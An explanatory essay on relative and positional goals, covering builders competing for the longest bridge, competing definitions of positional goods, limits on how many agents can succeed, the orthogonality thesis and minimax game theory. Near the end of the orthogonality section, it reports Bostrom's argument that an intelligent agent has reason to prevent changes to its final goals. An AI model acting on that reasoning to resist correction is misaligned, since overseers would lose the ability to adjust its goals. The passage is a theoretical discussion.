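# Relative and Positional Goals That Not Everyone Can Achieve

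## What relative and positional goals are

Some goals concern one agent alone, while others concern how an agent compares with other agents. Suppose two builders each want a long bridge, which both take to mean at least 500 metres. The first can build 300 metres and the second 400, so both fail. If each becomes twice as good at building, their bridges reach 600 and 800 metres and both succeed. But if each wants the longest bridge, the second builder succeeds and the first fails both before and after the improvement. The first could overtake the second by improving faster, but then the second would fail, so they cannot both succeed however much each improves.

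A builder who wants a 500-metre bridge has an absolute goal, meaning that one can judge whether the builder has achieved it without comparing the builder with anyone else. If the builder instead wants the longest bridge, the goal is relative, because success depends on how the builder compares with others. It is also positional, meaning that it is a relative goal about rank, such as being first. Some relative goals are not positional. For example, a builder might want a bridge 50 metres longer than the local average, regardless of its rank.

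A set of goals is jointly satisfiable when at least one possible outcome achieves all of them. Capability is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims at. Two builders who each want a 500-metre bridge have jointly satisfiable goals even if both lack the capability to build one. If each wants the longest bridge, greater capability would let them reach more outcomes but would not make their goals jointly satisfiable, because no possible outcome contains two bridges that are each longer than the other.

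The wording of a goal does not always show whether it is absolute or relative. "Long" is an absolute standard only because the builders fixed it at 500 metres. If they instead call a bridge long when it exceeds what people nearby are used to, the standard changes as others build. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass, 2023) discusses a similar example from Adam Smith. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, Smith supposed, but a day-labourer in the Europe of his time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. What someone must wear to appear in public without shame depends on what everyone else wears, even though the goal sounds absolute.

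### Goals that mix the two

Many goals have an absolute part and a relative part. A runner may want both a better time and a better place, and as Cass points out, all the runners in a race can improve their times while their ranks stay the same. A house keeps out the rain whatever the neighbours own, and it may also impress them. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Alpizar, 2001) found in survey experiments that absolute consumption matters to people even for cars and housing, which economists widely regard as highly positional.

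A simple formula describes the mix. Let x be what the agent has, in metres of bridge or units of income. Let m be the average in the agent's reference group, the set of others with whom the agent compares itself. The agent puts a weight of 1 − g on what it has and a weight of g on how far it is ahead of the average, so that its benefit u is

u = (1 − g)·x + g·(x − m) = x − g·m

The number g, the degree of positionality, is the share of the benefit of an extra unit that comes from having more than others. If the agent gets one more unit while m stays fixed, the absolute part of u rises by 1 − g and the relative part by g, so g is the share of the one-unit total gain that comes from having more than others. A goal is purely absolute when g = 0 and purely relative when g = 1. Where a particular good falls between them has to be measured. In *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?*, Martinsson,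 Johansson-Stenman and Carlsson (2003) put income and cars high on the scale in Sweden and leisure near the bottom.

If everyone gains one unit, both x and m rise by one, so u becomes (x + 1) − g·(m + 1), an increase of 1 − g. This means u rises by half a unit when g = 0.5 and doesn't change when g = 1. The table shows how much one agent's u changes in a large group, where a single agent's gain hardly moves the average.

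| Who gains one unit | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this agent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Everyone | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone except this agent | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The top row shows why agents keep trying when g = 1. An agent gets the full benefit of its own gain if the others stand still, and loses a full unit if it stands still while the others gain. The incentive to build is therefore as strong for a purely relative goal as for a purely absolute one, although in the relative case the agents' efforts cancel out.

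When g = 1, uneven growth can still change individuals' benefits. If two agents hold 6 and 2 units, the average is 4 and their benefits are +2 and −2. If both double their holdings, the average becomes 8 and the benefits become +4 and −4. The richer agent is better off and the poorer one is worse off, but the total benefit is still zero. Some economists compare holdings by ratio instead of by difference, and by that measure doubling everyone's holdings changes no one's benefit. Rank is even less sensitive to growth. A builder who wants the longest bridge has to beat the best rival, not the average, so growth that preserves the order of the builders doesn't affect whether the builder achieves that goal.

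The formula treats g as given, but people can sometimes lower it. Cass distinguishes "position-sensitive" goods, whose value happens to depend on relative position, from "position-defined" goods, which consist in holding a certain position. Education as a route to employment is position-sensitive. A degree is worth more when fewer rivals have one, but only because of how employers hire. A society that paid equal wages or drew lots for jobs would weaken the link. First place in a race is position-defined. If the organisers gave every runner a gold medal, the runners would lose what they wanted, because the medal would no longer mark out the best runner. Status is also position-defined, and Cass cites John Rawls's remark that a high status assumes lower ones beneath it.

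### Two meanings of "positional good"

The literature on these goals is mostly about goods, and it uses the term "positional good" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he divided the economy into a material part, whose output can keep growing with productivity, and a positional part, whose output cannot. He never defined the term precisely, but *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs a definition from his examples and how he used the term. On this definition, a positional good is a scarce good whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some of these goods are physically scarce, like unspoilt landscapes and paintings by old masters, and others are scarce for social reasons, like leadership jobs or tourist destinations that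 nobody else has discovered. Because supply cannot expand to meet demand, who gets the good depends on relative income or on place in some other ranking that gives access to it.

A beachfront house is a positional good. If a stretch of coast has ten houses and fifty families want one, the houses go to the ten families willing and able to pay the most. If all fifty incomes double and tastes stay the same, the price rises and the same ten families get the houses. In a similar example on the economics site Econlib, narrowing the income gap between the top bidders for Picassos and everyone else doesn't change who gets the paintings, as long as the same people remain the top bidders.

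The families need not care about one another. They may only want to swim before breakfast, which is an absolute goal. Their goals conflict because there are only ten houses, so each family also needs to be among the ten highest bidders, which is a positional goal adopted as a means. Wasteful competition can break out over things that people want for their own sake, even if nobody is envious or wants status. Tyssedal regards this as the insight that later writers lost.

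Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift gave the term its other meaning in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006), and most philosophers have followed them. They call a good positional if its absolute value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. *More on Positional Goods* (Harry, 2004), a blog post with the abstract of a draft, described such goods as ones that "fuse concerns with absolutes and relativities". The beachfront house again qualifies, but now because its value to the family that lives in it depends on how many of their peers have one and how large those are. When the peers acquire bigger beachfront houses, this family's house loses value even though the house itself hasn't changed.

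The two meanings differ in what would happen if engineers extended the coast and made room for forty more houses. Hirsch's problem would disappear, since every family could have a house by the sea. In Brighouse and Swift's sense, the original ten owners' houses would become less valuable to them, to the extent that they valued having what their peers lacked. The two senses can also apply to different things within a single competition. When a political party chooses a new leader, the leadership is a positional good for Hirsch because there is only one. The candidates' degrees are positional for Brighouse and Swift because a degree helps its holder less when the rival has a better one. Economists often use another definition, due to Robert Frank, in which a positional good is one whose value depends relatively heavily on comparison with others in its category. It covers cases in which nobody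 is competing, such as when a pair of headphones can sound worse to its owner after an hour with a newer pair.

Tyssedal argues that Hirsch's sense is the more basic, which bears on what greater capability can achieve. Suppose that ten people are looking for work and the only three attractive jobs go to the three with the most education. If all ten study for another two years, there are still three attractive jobs. Tyssedal also uses the example against Brighouse and Swift's claim that "levelling down", or taking a positional good from those who have more of it, benefits those who have less in at least some respect. If the top candidates had less education, there would still be three attractive jobs. If everyone ended up equally educated, employers would need another way to choose, and nobody can say in advance that it would favour those who did badly before. Tyssedal considers the chance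 that it might too slight to count as a benefit. This seems too quick if employers use a lottery, since a candidate who had no prospect of an attractive job would then have three chances in ten, although the number of attractive jobs would stay the same.

Brighouse and Swift warned that growth in the supply of a positional good cannot gradually lift the worse off because, in a passage Freiman (2014) quotes in *Priority and Position*, "the only way to give more to some is to give less to others". This is right about education regarded purely as a place in a queue. Cass reports Freiman's answer that there may be room for growth in what people are queuing for. If allowing some people much more education leads to new industries and more good jobs, those with less education may gain as well. Whether general improvement helps in such a case depends on whether people want the place in the queue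 for its own sake or for what it brings them, and on whether there can be more of what it brings.

### Zero-sum or win-lose

Hirsch called positional competition a zero-sum game, meaning that the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. Philosophers kept the label after they had changed the meaning of "positional", and *A Losing Game* (Drissen 2023) argues that they should have dropped it. The label fits Hirsch's sense because one counts houses, so one family's gain of a house cancels out another's loss. (Tyssedal thinks that even this is only roughly right, because a nearly fixed supply can grow a little and because Hirsch himself complained that such competition is wasteful, which makes the total negative.) In Brighouse and Swift's sense, one has to count what the good is worth to each person, and there is no reason for one person's gain to equal another's loss.

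In Drissen's example, Ana and Ben are competing for a party leadership. Ana has wanted the job all her life and Ben would quite like it, so she stands to gain or lose more than he does. The winner's gain would equal the loser's loss only if both cared to exactly the same degree. Drissen argues that gains and losses also fail to match if value depends on the access to power, jobs or housing that a position objectively brings, rather than on how people feel. When wealthy households compete for the biggest house, the winner gains a little prestige, but the competition can push up prices across the neighbourhood until poorer households have to leave. A gain of 5 for one party may come with a loss of 1 or 10 for another.

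One defence of the zero-sum label applies it only to pure status. If the total amount of status is fixed, whatever Ana gains Ben must lose, regardless of how either feels about it. Drissen grants that this may be coherent but finds it useless, since people have status only through something like a job, a house or a car, which brings other benefits and costs. The formula for mixed goals supports her. If every agent has g = 1 and the same scale of benefit, and m is the average over all of them, the benefits x − m always add up to zero. If some agents have a g below 1, or one cares twice as much as another, the benefits in general don't add up to zero.

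Drissen instead uses the term "win-lose", meaning that one party's gain necessarily involves a loss for another, while the total may be above or below zero. This is an improvement, although "necessarily" is too strong if it covers the whole of a competition. She infers that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. That is true of the prize, or of the purely positional part of a good, but not of a mixed good, where one more unit for everyone raises every u by 1 − g. It is also not true when competing uses up resources. If Ana and Ben both halve their campaign spending and Ana still wins, both are better off. Drissen allows for non-positional benefits and for waste in her discussion, and the abstract that Harry posted similarly allows that an unequal distribution may leave people worse off with respect to one good and better off all things considered.

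When the only question is who wins, a two-person win-lose competition can be treated as zero-sum, because standard game theory gives each player's benefits an arbitrary unit. Suppose Ana's victory is worth 5 to her and −10 to Ben, with Ben's victory set at zero for both. Dividing her numbers by 5 and his by 10 gives +1 and −1, and neither would act differently. This doesn't work if competing takes effort that the players would rather avoid, because some outcomes are then better for both players than others, and changing the units can't alter that.

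The label matters much more when someone has to judge whether a competition is good. In Drissen's example, a better-off person wins 5 units of well-being at the expense of someone worse off. A utilitarian adds up gains and losses. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off, here double. The leximin rule gives the worst off absolute priority. If the loser is the worst-off person, the verdicts are as follows.

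| Loss to the worse-off person | Utilitarian total | Total with the loss counted twice | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +3 | Reject |
| 5 (zero-sum) | 0 | −5 | Reject |
| 10 | −5 | −15 | Reject |

Positional competitions can fall in any of the rows, so the utilitarian and the prioritarian both have to find out how large the gains and losses are. If all positional competition were zero-sum, only the middle row would apply. The utilitarian would then have to be indifferent to every such competition, and the prioritarian would have to oppose every one that the better-off party wins.

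Only one bridge can be the longest, whether the competition is zero-sum or win-lose, but the two also differ in what happens when competitors improve. If the competition is strictly zero-sum, the total benefit to the builders stays at zero however skilled they become. If it is win-lose, the total can rise, for instance because a longer bridge is also more useful to its owner, or it can fall because the two builders spend more and more competing for the same title.

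## How many relative goals can be achieved at once

If two builders each want to build the longest bridge, either can succeed, but not both. Let S₁ and S₂ mean that the first and second builders succeed, and let ◇ mean "possibly". Then ◇S₁ and ◇S₂ are both true, but ◇(S₁ and S₂) is false. In contrast, ◇(S₁ and S₂) would imply both ◇S₁ and ◇S₂, because each builder succeeds in any outcome where both do.

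Inferring that goals can all be achieved together because each can be achieved separately is a quantifier shift fallacy, a step from "for each x there is a y" to "there is one y for every x". *The Quantifier Shift Fallacy*, a short note on logic, gives the example of a university where every class has a teacher, which doesn't imply that one teacher teaches every class. In its other example, Aquinas infers that at some time nothing existed from the premise that each thing fails to exist at some time. In the bridge case, x is a builder and y is an outcome. Each builder wins in some possible outcome, but there is no outcome in which they all win.

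Pointing out the fallacy doesn't prove that a given set of goals conflicts. Two builders who each want a 500-metre bridge can each succeed, and they can also both succeed. Showing a conflict requires looking at what the goals mean. Thomas Hobbes did this for glory in *De Cive* (1651). He compared glory to honour and wrote that if everyone has it, nobody does, because both consist in "comparison and precellence", or surpassing others. He concluded that no large or lasting society could begin from the desire for glory.

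Hobbes's argument works if honour means standing above everyone else, but not if it means having no superior, because nobody in a society of equals has a superior. He also describes glory as having a good opinion of oneself, which everyone could have at once, provided some overrate themselves. Two builders can likewise both believe they have the longest bridge, but their conflict is over who really has it.

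### Failing at a goal and being unable to achieve it

A builder who falls short of 500 metres lacks the capability, which practice or better tools might provide. Hobbes makes a similar point when he separates desiring something from being fit to attain it. He says that infants and the untaught may want society without being fit for it, and that education makes them fit.

Some goals are out of reach for any agent in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia article about the goals intelligent agents could have, gives the example of an agent that wants a digital description of the quantum state of the universe to have an SHA-512 hash of zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any data into a string of 512 ones and zeros. Nobody knows a much better way to get a chosen string than trying inputs one by one, which would take around 10¹⁵⁴ attempts,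 and here each attempt means changing the universe. The universe has so many possible states that some probably have a hash of zero, but no agent could bring one about on purpose.

Arbital's other example is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. This goal contradicts itself, so even an agent with unlimited skill and no competitors would fail to achieve it.

Arbital asks whether people could achieve the goals in the hash and apples examples if aliens offered to pay them for it. They couldn't in either case. But if the aliens offered a fortune to whoever has the longest bridge, both builders would know how to try to earn it. Either could succeed, but not both, because their goals conflict.

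| Why the agent fails | Example | Does some outcome achieve the goal? | Would more capability help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capability | A 500-metre bridge, for a builder who can manage 300 | Yes | Yes |
| Intractable goal | A hash of zero for the state of the universe | Probably | Only at a level no agent could reach in practice |
| Contradictory goal | A number of apples that is both even and odd | No | No |
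| Conflict with other agents' goals | The longest bridge, when a rival wants it too | Yes | It helps one agent at the other's expense |

Goals that conflict when two people hold them separately become a contradiction when one person holds both. Suppose a coach trains both builders and wants each to have the longest bridge. The coach's goal contradicts itself, as the goal about the apples does. Each builder's own goal is coherent, and neither builder has made a mistake, but their two goals together amount to the coach's goal.

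Conflict and lack of capability can also both explain the same defeat. If the builder of a 300-metre bridge loses to the builder of a 400-metre one, the conflict between their goals explains why one of them had to lose, and lack of capability explains why it was the builder of the shorter bridge.

Conflicts can also depend on facts that might change. Tyssedal traces Hirsch's idea of positional goods partly to the economist Roy Harrod, who in 1958 used the term "oligarchic wealth" for satisfactions that a minority can enjoy but the majority never could. Harrod's examples include living in the choicest part of New York and having a mansion that requires a great deal of personal service. Suppose that each mansion needs ten full-time servants, who can't have mansions of their own. Among 100 people, at most nine can have a mansion, because ten owners would need 100 servants.

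But wanting a mansion with that much service is an absolute goal. If machines did the work, the limit of nine would disappear, while the limit of one on the longest bridge would remain. "Never in any circumstances" is therefore too strong for the mansions. Tyssedal makes a similar point about Hirsch's congested roads, which could in the long run become available to everyone, so Hirsch's category and Harrod's aren't quite the same.

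### Counting the successes

Suppose 100 agents each hold some amount of a resource, and all have the same relative goal. The maximum number who can succeed at once depends on the comparison the goal involves.

If each agent wants to have more than every other agent, at most one can succeed, because two successful agents would each need to have more than the other. If 100 agents each want to be in the top tenth and there are no ties, exactly ten succeed, because each rank goes to one agent and only the top ten ranks count as success. Redistribution that creates no ties can change which agents succeed, but not how many.

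Suppose instead that each of the 100 agents wants at least twice the mean, that nobody can hold less than zero, and that the total is above zero. Call the mean m, so that the total is 100m. If k agents succeed, together they hold at least 2mk. They can't hold more than the total, because the others hold zero or more, so 2mk ≤ 100m and k ≤ 50. Fifty agents succeed if they hold two units each and the other fifty hold nothing, since the mean is then one unit. By the same reasoning, at most 100/c agents can have at least c times the mean. Up to ten agents can have ten times the mean, and only one can have a hundred times the mean.

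The limit of 50 depends on both conditions. If agents can go into debt, 99 of them can hold two units each while the last owes 98. The mean is still one unit, so 99 agents succeed. If nobody holds anything, twice the mean is zero, so all 100 succeed.

Having more than the mean is a milder goal. The 100 agents can't all achieve it, because their total would then exceed 100 times the mean, but 99 can. If 99 agents hold one unit each and one agent holds nothing, the mean is 0.99 and everyone except that agent is above it. If the goal is to have more than the median, up to 50 agents can achieve it, since the 50 smallest holdings can't be above the median.

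Finally, each agent may want only to hold at least as much as everyone else. All 100 can achieve this by holding the same amount, so some relative goals can be achieved by everyone at once. This one doesn't even require any capability, since 100 builders who each want a bridge no shorter than anyone else's can all succeed by building nothing.

| Goal shared by all 100 agents | Most successes | Fewest successes |
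|---|---|---|
| Strictly more than every other agent | 1 | 0 |
| A place in the top tenth, without ties | 10 | 10 |
| At least twice the mean (no debts, total above zero) | 50 | 0 |
| More than the median | 50 | 0 |
| More than the mean | 99 | 0 |
| No less than any other agent | 100 | 1 |

The zeros in the last column come from outcomes in which everyone holds the same amount. The last row has a minimum of one because somebody always has the largest holding or ties for it.

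None of these proofs depends on the agents' total holdings or skill, so greater capability can't raise any of the maximums. If every agent's holding grows a thousandfold, the same agents succeed as before. Uneven growth can still change the number who succeed, even from the minimum to the maximum or the reverse. For example, if 100 agents start with equal holdings, none of them is above the mean. If 99 of them then double their holdings, those 99 are above it.

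Most agents must fail if they all want first place, a place in the top tenth or three times the mean, but 99 out of 100 can succeed if they all want to be above the mean. When the goal is a multiple of the mean, most must fail if the multiple is greater than two, and half can succeed if it is exactly two. Most agents may still fail at a goal that most could achieve. For example, if one agent holds 100 units and the other 99 hold one unit each, the mean is 1.99 and only one agent is above it. A different distribution could put more agents above the mean, but no distribution could put eleven agents in the top ten.

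The common claim that the total amount of status is fixed needs the same care. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, describes status as a relative concept that cannot increase on average. Even if that is right, anywhere from none to 99 of 100 people could have more status than the average. A fixed average also doesn't show how hard people will compete for status as they get richer. According to the paper, one might expect more status-seeking in richer societies, because the marginal benefits of consumption fall more than those of status as consumption grows. But price changes may outweigh this effect, so the paper finds no reason to assume in advance that richer societies seek status more.

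All these counts assume that every agent has the same goal. If one runner wants to come first, another wants to finish in the top two and a third wants to finish in the top three, all of them can succeed. A hundred agents with positional goals can all succeed if each wants a different rank. Positional goals conflict when the agents who want certain places outnumber those places. If the 100 agents form 50 pairs of rivals and each wants only to beat its rival, exactly 50 succeed if there are no ties.

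### Ties and partial orderings

In the table, the number of agents who can succeed at once rises from 1 to 100 if a tie counts as success, so the wording of a goal matters. "I want to win" usually means that nobody else wins, while "I don't want to lose" allows a draw. "The top tenth" is ambiguous in the same way. If all 100 agents tie, they are all in the top tenth if that means having fewer than ten agents ahead, but none of them is if it means having at least 90 behind.

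With ties, an agent can also move up a level without anyone else moving down one. Suppose Alice is at the top of an organisation, Bob and Carol share the middle level, and Dave is at the bottom. If Dave gets a promotion to the middle level, Bob and Carol stay where they are. Bob still has what he wanted if his goal was to be at the middle level or higher, but not if his goal was to be above Dave.

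Whether the ranks in a race always add up to the same total depends on how the scorer records ties. Four runners who finish separately have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. If the first two tie and the scorer ranks both of them 1, the total falls to 9, because the second runner has moved up and nobody has moved down. If the scorer instead gives both the average of ranks 1 and 2, which is 1.5, the total stays at 10.

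In a partial ordering, two items can be unequal without either ranking above the other. Suppose one bridge surpasses another only if it is at least as long and at least as wide, and either longer or wider. If one bridge is 600 metres long and 10 metres wide and another is 500 metres long and 20 metres wide, neither surpasses the other and they are not equal. Both builders can be unsurpassed, and so can 100 builders if each bridge is longer and narrower than the one before. This is why some people suggest that a society with several status ladders has room for more people at the top.

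But a partial ordering doesn't help builders who want to surpass everyone else. At most one of them can do so, as before, and when bridges differ in both length and width, there may be no such builder. In a ranking by length alone, without ties, the builder whom nobody surpasses also surpasses everyone else. When some bridges are incomparable, it becomes easier to be unsurpassed but harder to surpass everyone else.

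### Rings of rivals

Goals can conflict even if no two agents want to outdo each other. Suppose A wants to outdo B, B wants to outdo C, and C wants to outdo A. If they compete on a single scale, such as bridge length, they can't all succeed. If A's bridge is longer than B's and B's is longer than C's, then A's is also longer than C's, so C fails. Two can succeed, for instance if A, B and C build bridges of 300, 200 and 100 metres. Without ties, the three builders can be ranked in six ways. Two builders succeed in three of these rankings, and only one succeeds in the other three.

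Any two of these goals can be achieved together, so checking them in pairs wouldn't reveal the conflict. But the conflict is mild, and it gets milder as the ring grows. If 100 agents form a ring and each wants to outdo only the next, 99 of them can succeed.

The ring of three is an obstacle only because length is transitive, meaning that if one bridge is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. In rock-paper-scissors, "beats" isn't transitive. If A plays rock, B plays scissors and C plays paper, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three succeed.

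The three players can't each beat both of the others. At most one player can, because two players who did so would have to beat each other. When rock, scissors and paper are all in play, no player beats both opponents, and each player loses to someone. In a ranking by length, by contrast, at least one builder always has no superior. A circular relation therefore helps when each agent wants to beat a different opponent, but not when they all want to be champion.

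We can test whether demands of this kind can all be met on a single scale by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent it wants to outdo. They can all be met exactly when the arrows contain no loop. If there is a loop, meeting every demand would put some agent ahead of itself, because the ordering is transitive. If there is no loop, following the arrows eventually leads to an agent who doesn't need to outdo anyone. We can put that agent last, remove it, and repeat with those who remain, which produces an order that meets every demand. If the relation doesn't have to be transitive, the demands conflict only when two agents each want to outdo the other.

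Rings can cause stranger problems when goals refer directly to other agents' success or failure. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay on the goals that artificial agents could have, describes an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart one particular agent. If A wants a 500-metre bridge and B wants only for A to fail, exactly one of them succeeds in every outcome. But suppose that A wants only for B to fail, B wants only for C to fail, and C wants only for A to fail. If A succeeds, then B has failed, so C has succeeded, so A has failed. If A fails, then B and C have both succeeded, but B succeeds only if C fails. Both cases are contradictory, so these goals don't settle what would count as success. Goals that compare lengths or scores avoid this problem, because whose bridge is longer doesn't depend on who succeeded.

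### What the orthogonality thesis implies

Even brilliant agents can have goals that they will never achieve. The orthogonality thesis, from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), who states the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have the memory for complicated motives, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

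On this view, two highly intelligent builders could both want to build the longest bridge, and both could exist at the same time. At least one of them will fail. This isn't a counterexample to the thesis, because the builder who fails still has the goal and the intelligence. A highly intelligent agent could have any of these goals, but inferring that a world of such agents could achieve them all would be a quantifier shift.

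If anything, the thesis implies that some sets of highly intelligent agents could have goals that can't all be achieved, even without any competition for rank. If almost any goal is available to a highly intelligent agent, then for almost any such agent there could be an equally intelligent anti-agent that wants it to fail, and the two can't both get what they want.

Arbital states a stronger form of the thesis, in which goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals". An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needn't be any more twisted or inefficient than one that makes them for money, because both have to work out which actions produce the most paperclips. How tractable a relative goal is depends on who else is competing. A highly intelligent agent may find it easy to build the longest bridge if its rivals are human, but very hard if one of them is as capable as itself.

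This matters for definitions that tie intelligence to success. *General purpose intelligence* judges an agent by whether it can effectively achieve its goals in general situations. If we only counted successes, an agent that came second in a race among a hundred equals would look less intelligent than if it had run alone, even though its abilities would be the same. A fair test has to account for the competition. Bostrom avoids this problem by defining intelligence in terms of skill.

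The essay also says that the thesis is false if taken literally, and narrows it to goals that aren't too complex for an agent to work with and that don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. In one example of an excluded goal, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement for the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a Gödel statement, which the system can't prove. As the agent improves, so does the imagined being, and the statement to be proved changes. Greater capability therefore doesn't bring the agent closer to this relative goal, even though it has no rivals.

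The narrower thesis also excludes the goal of being the most intelligent agent, because that goal refers to the agent's own intelligence. It probably doesn't need to, since high intelligence hardly prevents an agent from wanting to be the most intelligent. The exclusion makes more sense for the goal of being the least intelligent. The narrower thesis still covers goals such as having the longest bridge or the largest share of a resource.

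Arbital adds that the thesis is about the whole range of possible agents and needn't hold for every design. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent design, can only care about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. It couldn't care about having the longest bridge, only about receiving a signal that it does. Two such agents could both receive that signal, at least if one of the signals was wrong. Both could then achieve their goals, for much the same reason that everyone can have glory if glory is only a good opinion of oneself.

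Rejecting the thesis wouldn't remove the conflict either. *General purpose intelligence* discusses an opposing view, which it calls convergence, that all the superintelligent systems humans could design would end up with one of a small set of goals. Suppose they all ended up with the same goal. If that goal were for everyone to have enough to eat, they could all succeed, but if each wanted to be first, having the same goal would make them conflict. Sharing a goal prevents conflict only if the same outcome counts as success for everyone who has it.

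An intelligent agent that can't come first may not adopt an easier goal, such as a place in the top two. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, a builder who wants only to have the longest bridge would get no closer to that goal by learning to like second place.

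Bostrom allows that agents may sometimes change their final goals on purpose, for example so that others can trust them to keep a bargain. Two builders who could inspect each other's goals might both switch from wanting the longest bridge to wanting a bridge no shorter than the other's, and a tie would then satisfy both. But a tie would not satisfy their original goals, so builders who want only to be strictly first have no reason to make the deal. They would need to also want something else, such as to spend less on building.

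## What game theory says when every player improves

Two builders who each want the longest bridge can't both succeed, and which one does depends on the skill of both. For two players with opposed aims, game theory shows that the opponent's mistakes limit how much a player can gain, and the player's own mistakes limit how much they can lose. If the opponent builds badly, even a modest bridge wins. If the opponent builds as well as anyone could, extra skill can still reduce a player's losses, even though it can't produce a gain.

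### The value of a two-player game

In a penalty kick in football, suppose the kicker aims left or right, and the goalkeeper dives to one of the same two sides before seeing where the ball is going. The kicker scores with these chances:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 60% | 90% |
| Kicker aims right | 90% | 70% |

The kicker wants a goal and the keeper wants to prevent one, so exactly one of them succeeds on each kick. Both do badly if they are predictable. If the kicker always aims right, a keeper who notices will always dive right, and the kicker will score 70% of the time. Always aiming left is worse, at 60%. If the keeper always dives to the same side, the kicker can aim at the other and score 90% of the time. Without randomizing, the kicker can guarantee a scoring rate of only 70%, and the keeper can't guarantee holding the kicker below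 90%.

Choosing at random closes this gap. If the kicker aims left with probability p, the percentage chance of a goal is 60p + 90(1 − p) when the keeper dives left and 90p + 70(1 − p) when the keeper dives right. Both equal 78 when p = 0.4, so a kicker who aims left 40% of the time scores 78% of the time whatever the keeper does. The keeper's calculation gives the same numbers in this example, so a keeper who dives left 40% of the time concedes 78% of kicks wherever the kicker aims.

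The value of this game is 78%, because the kicker can guarantee that much and the keeper can guarantee that it is no more. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options has a value. Let x and y be the two players' strategies, which may involve randomness, and let u(x, y) be the first player's average result. His minimax theorem states that

maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y) = v

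The left side is the highest average that the first player can guarantee, whatever the second player does. The middle is the lowest average that the second player can hold the first player to. By the theorem, these are always the same number v, the value of the game.

So no player can expect more than the game's value against an opponent who plays optimally. If a kicker averages more than 78% in this game, the keeper must be choosing badly.

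### Whose mistakes matter

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the amount that an opponent with the best possible reply wins beyond the value. An optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero. If e(x) and e(y) are the exploitabilities of the two players' strategies, then

v − e(x) ≤ u(x, y) ≤ v + e(y)

The first player gets at most v + e(y) against y, because the best reply to y earns that much by definition. The first player gets at least v − e(x) by playing x, because the second player's best reply to x leaves the first player with that much.

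Suppose the keeper dives left half the time instead of 40%. Aiming left now scores 75% of the time and aiming right 80%, so the keeper's exploitability is two percentage points. However the kicker chooses sides, this keeper concedes at most 80%. But a kicker who misjudges the keeper and always aims left scores only 75%, which is below the game's value even though the keeper has also made a mistake.

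The opponent's capability sets the upper limit on a player's average result, and the player's own capability sets the lower limit. As both players improve, the two limits move towards each other. When both play perfectly, the limits meet at v, and the rules of the game determine the average result.

A mistake doesn't always hurt the player who makes it, because the opponent may fail to exploit it. A kicker who always aims right still scores 78% of the time against a keeper who sticks to the optimal 40%. Likewise, a kicker who sticks to the optimal mix scores 78% against the keeper who dives left too often, and forgoes the two extra points. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a program that learns several kinds of game, calls such an optimal strategy "perfect defence". It doesn't lose on average against anyone, and it can win if the opponent makes mistakes. Only some mistakes help it, though.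 The kicker's optimal mix gains nothing against a keeper who favours one side, but it gains a lot against one who doesn't dive.

Winning more from a flawed opponent requires departing from the optimal strategy, which is risky. Li and Huang tested several ways of doing this in Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, against 24 scripted opponents, twelve of which had flaws spread thinly over many decisions. One program departed from optimal play only when it had strong evidence of a flaw, and it never departed from it against any of those twelve within the main test period. Another immediately played the best reply to its estimate of the opponent, and it lost 0.66 chips per hand against one of the twelve.

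Li and Huang's own program computes a reply on the assumption that the opponent has the suspected flaw with some probability p and otherwise plays freely. It uses the reply only if the amount a perfect opponent could win from it is within a fixed limit. Against one strongly flawed opponent, setting p at 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the exploitability of a full best reply. Over all 24 opponents, the program's long-run gain was 6.2 times that of the cautious one. Since both programs faced the same opponents, the difference came from their own capability. These were small games with scripted opponents, so the ratio may be very different elsewhere, but the result shows that a player gains little from an opponent's mistakes if it can't find and use them safely.

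### Choosing well and being able to do more

Professional footballers seem to choose sides in penalty kicks about as well as von Neumann's theorem requires. If both players choose optimally, a kicker should score equally often on either side, and a player's earlier choices should not help predict the next one. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested both predictions on penalty kicks from professional matches and found that the data closely fitted both. A professional who wants to score more often therefore has little to gain from trying to outguess other professionals.

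But the kicker can still learn to shoot better. The minimax theorem takes the four percentages in the table as given, although in football they depend on how hard the kicker shoots and how far the keeper can reach. A keeper can play optimally in the game theorist's sense, by diving left exactly 40% of the time, and still be weak because of a short reach. If better shooting adds five points to each percentage, the value rises from 78% to 83%, even if the keeper still chooses sides optimally. If the keeper then gains enough reach to take five points off each, the value falls back to 78%.

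"Nobody can expect more than the value against an optimal opponent" is therefore true only while the options and their results stay fixed. Chess meets this condition because every player has the same legal moves, and skill means choosing well among them. In a contest to build the longest bridge, however, a more capable builder can build bridges that were not an option before, so a builder with better tools can beat a rival who makes no mistakes.

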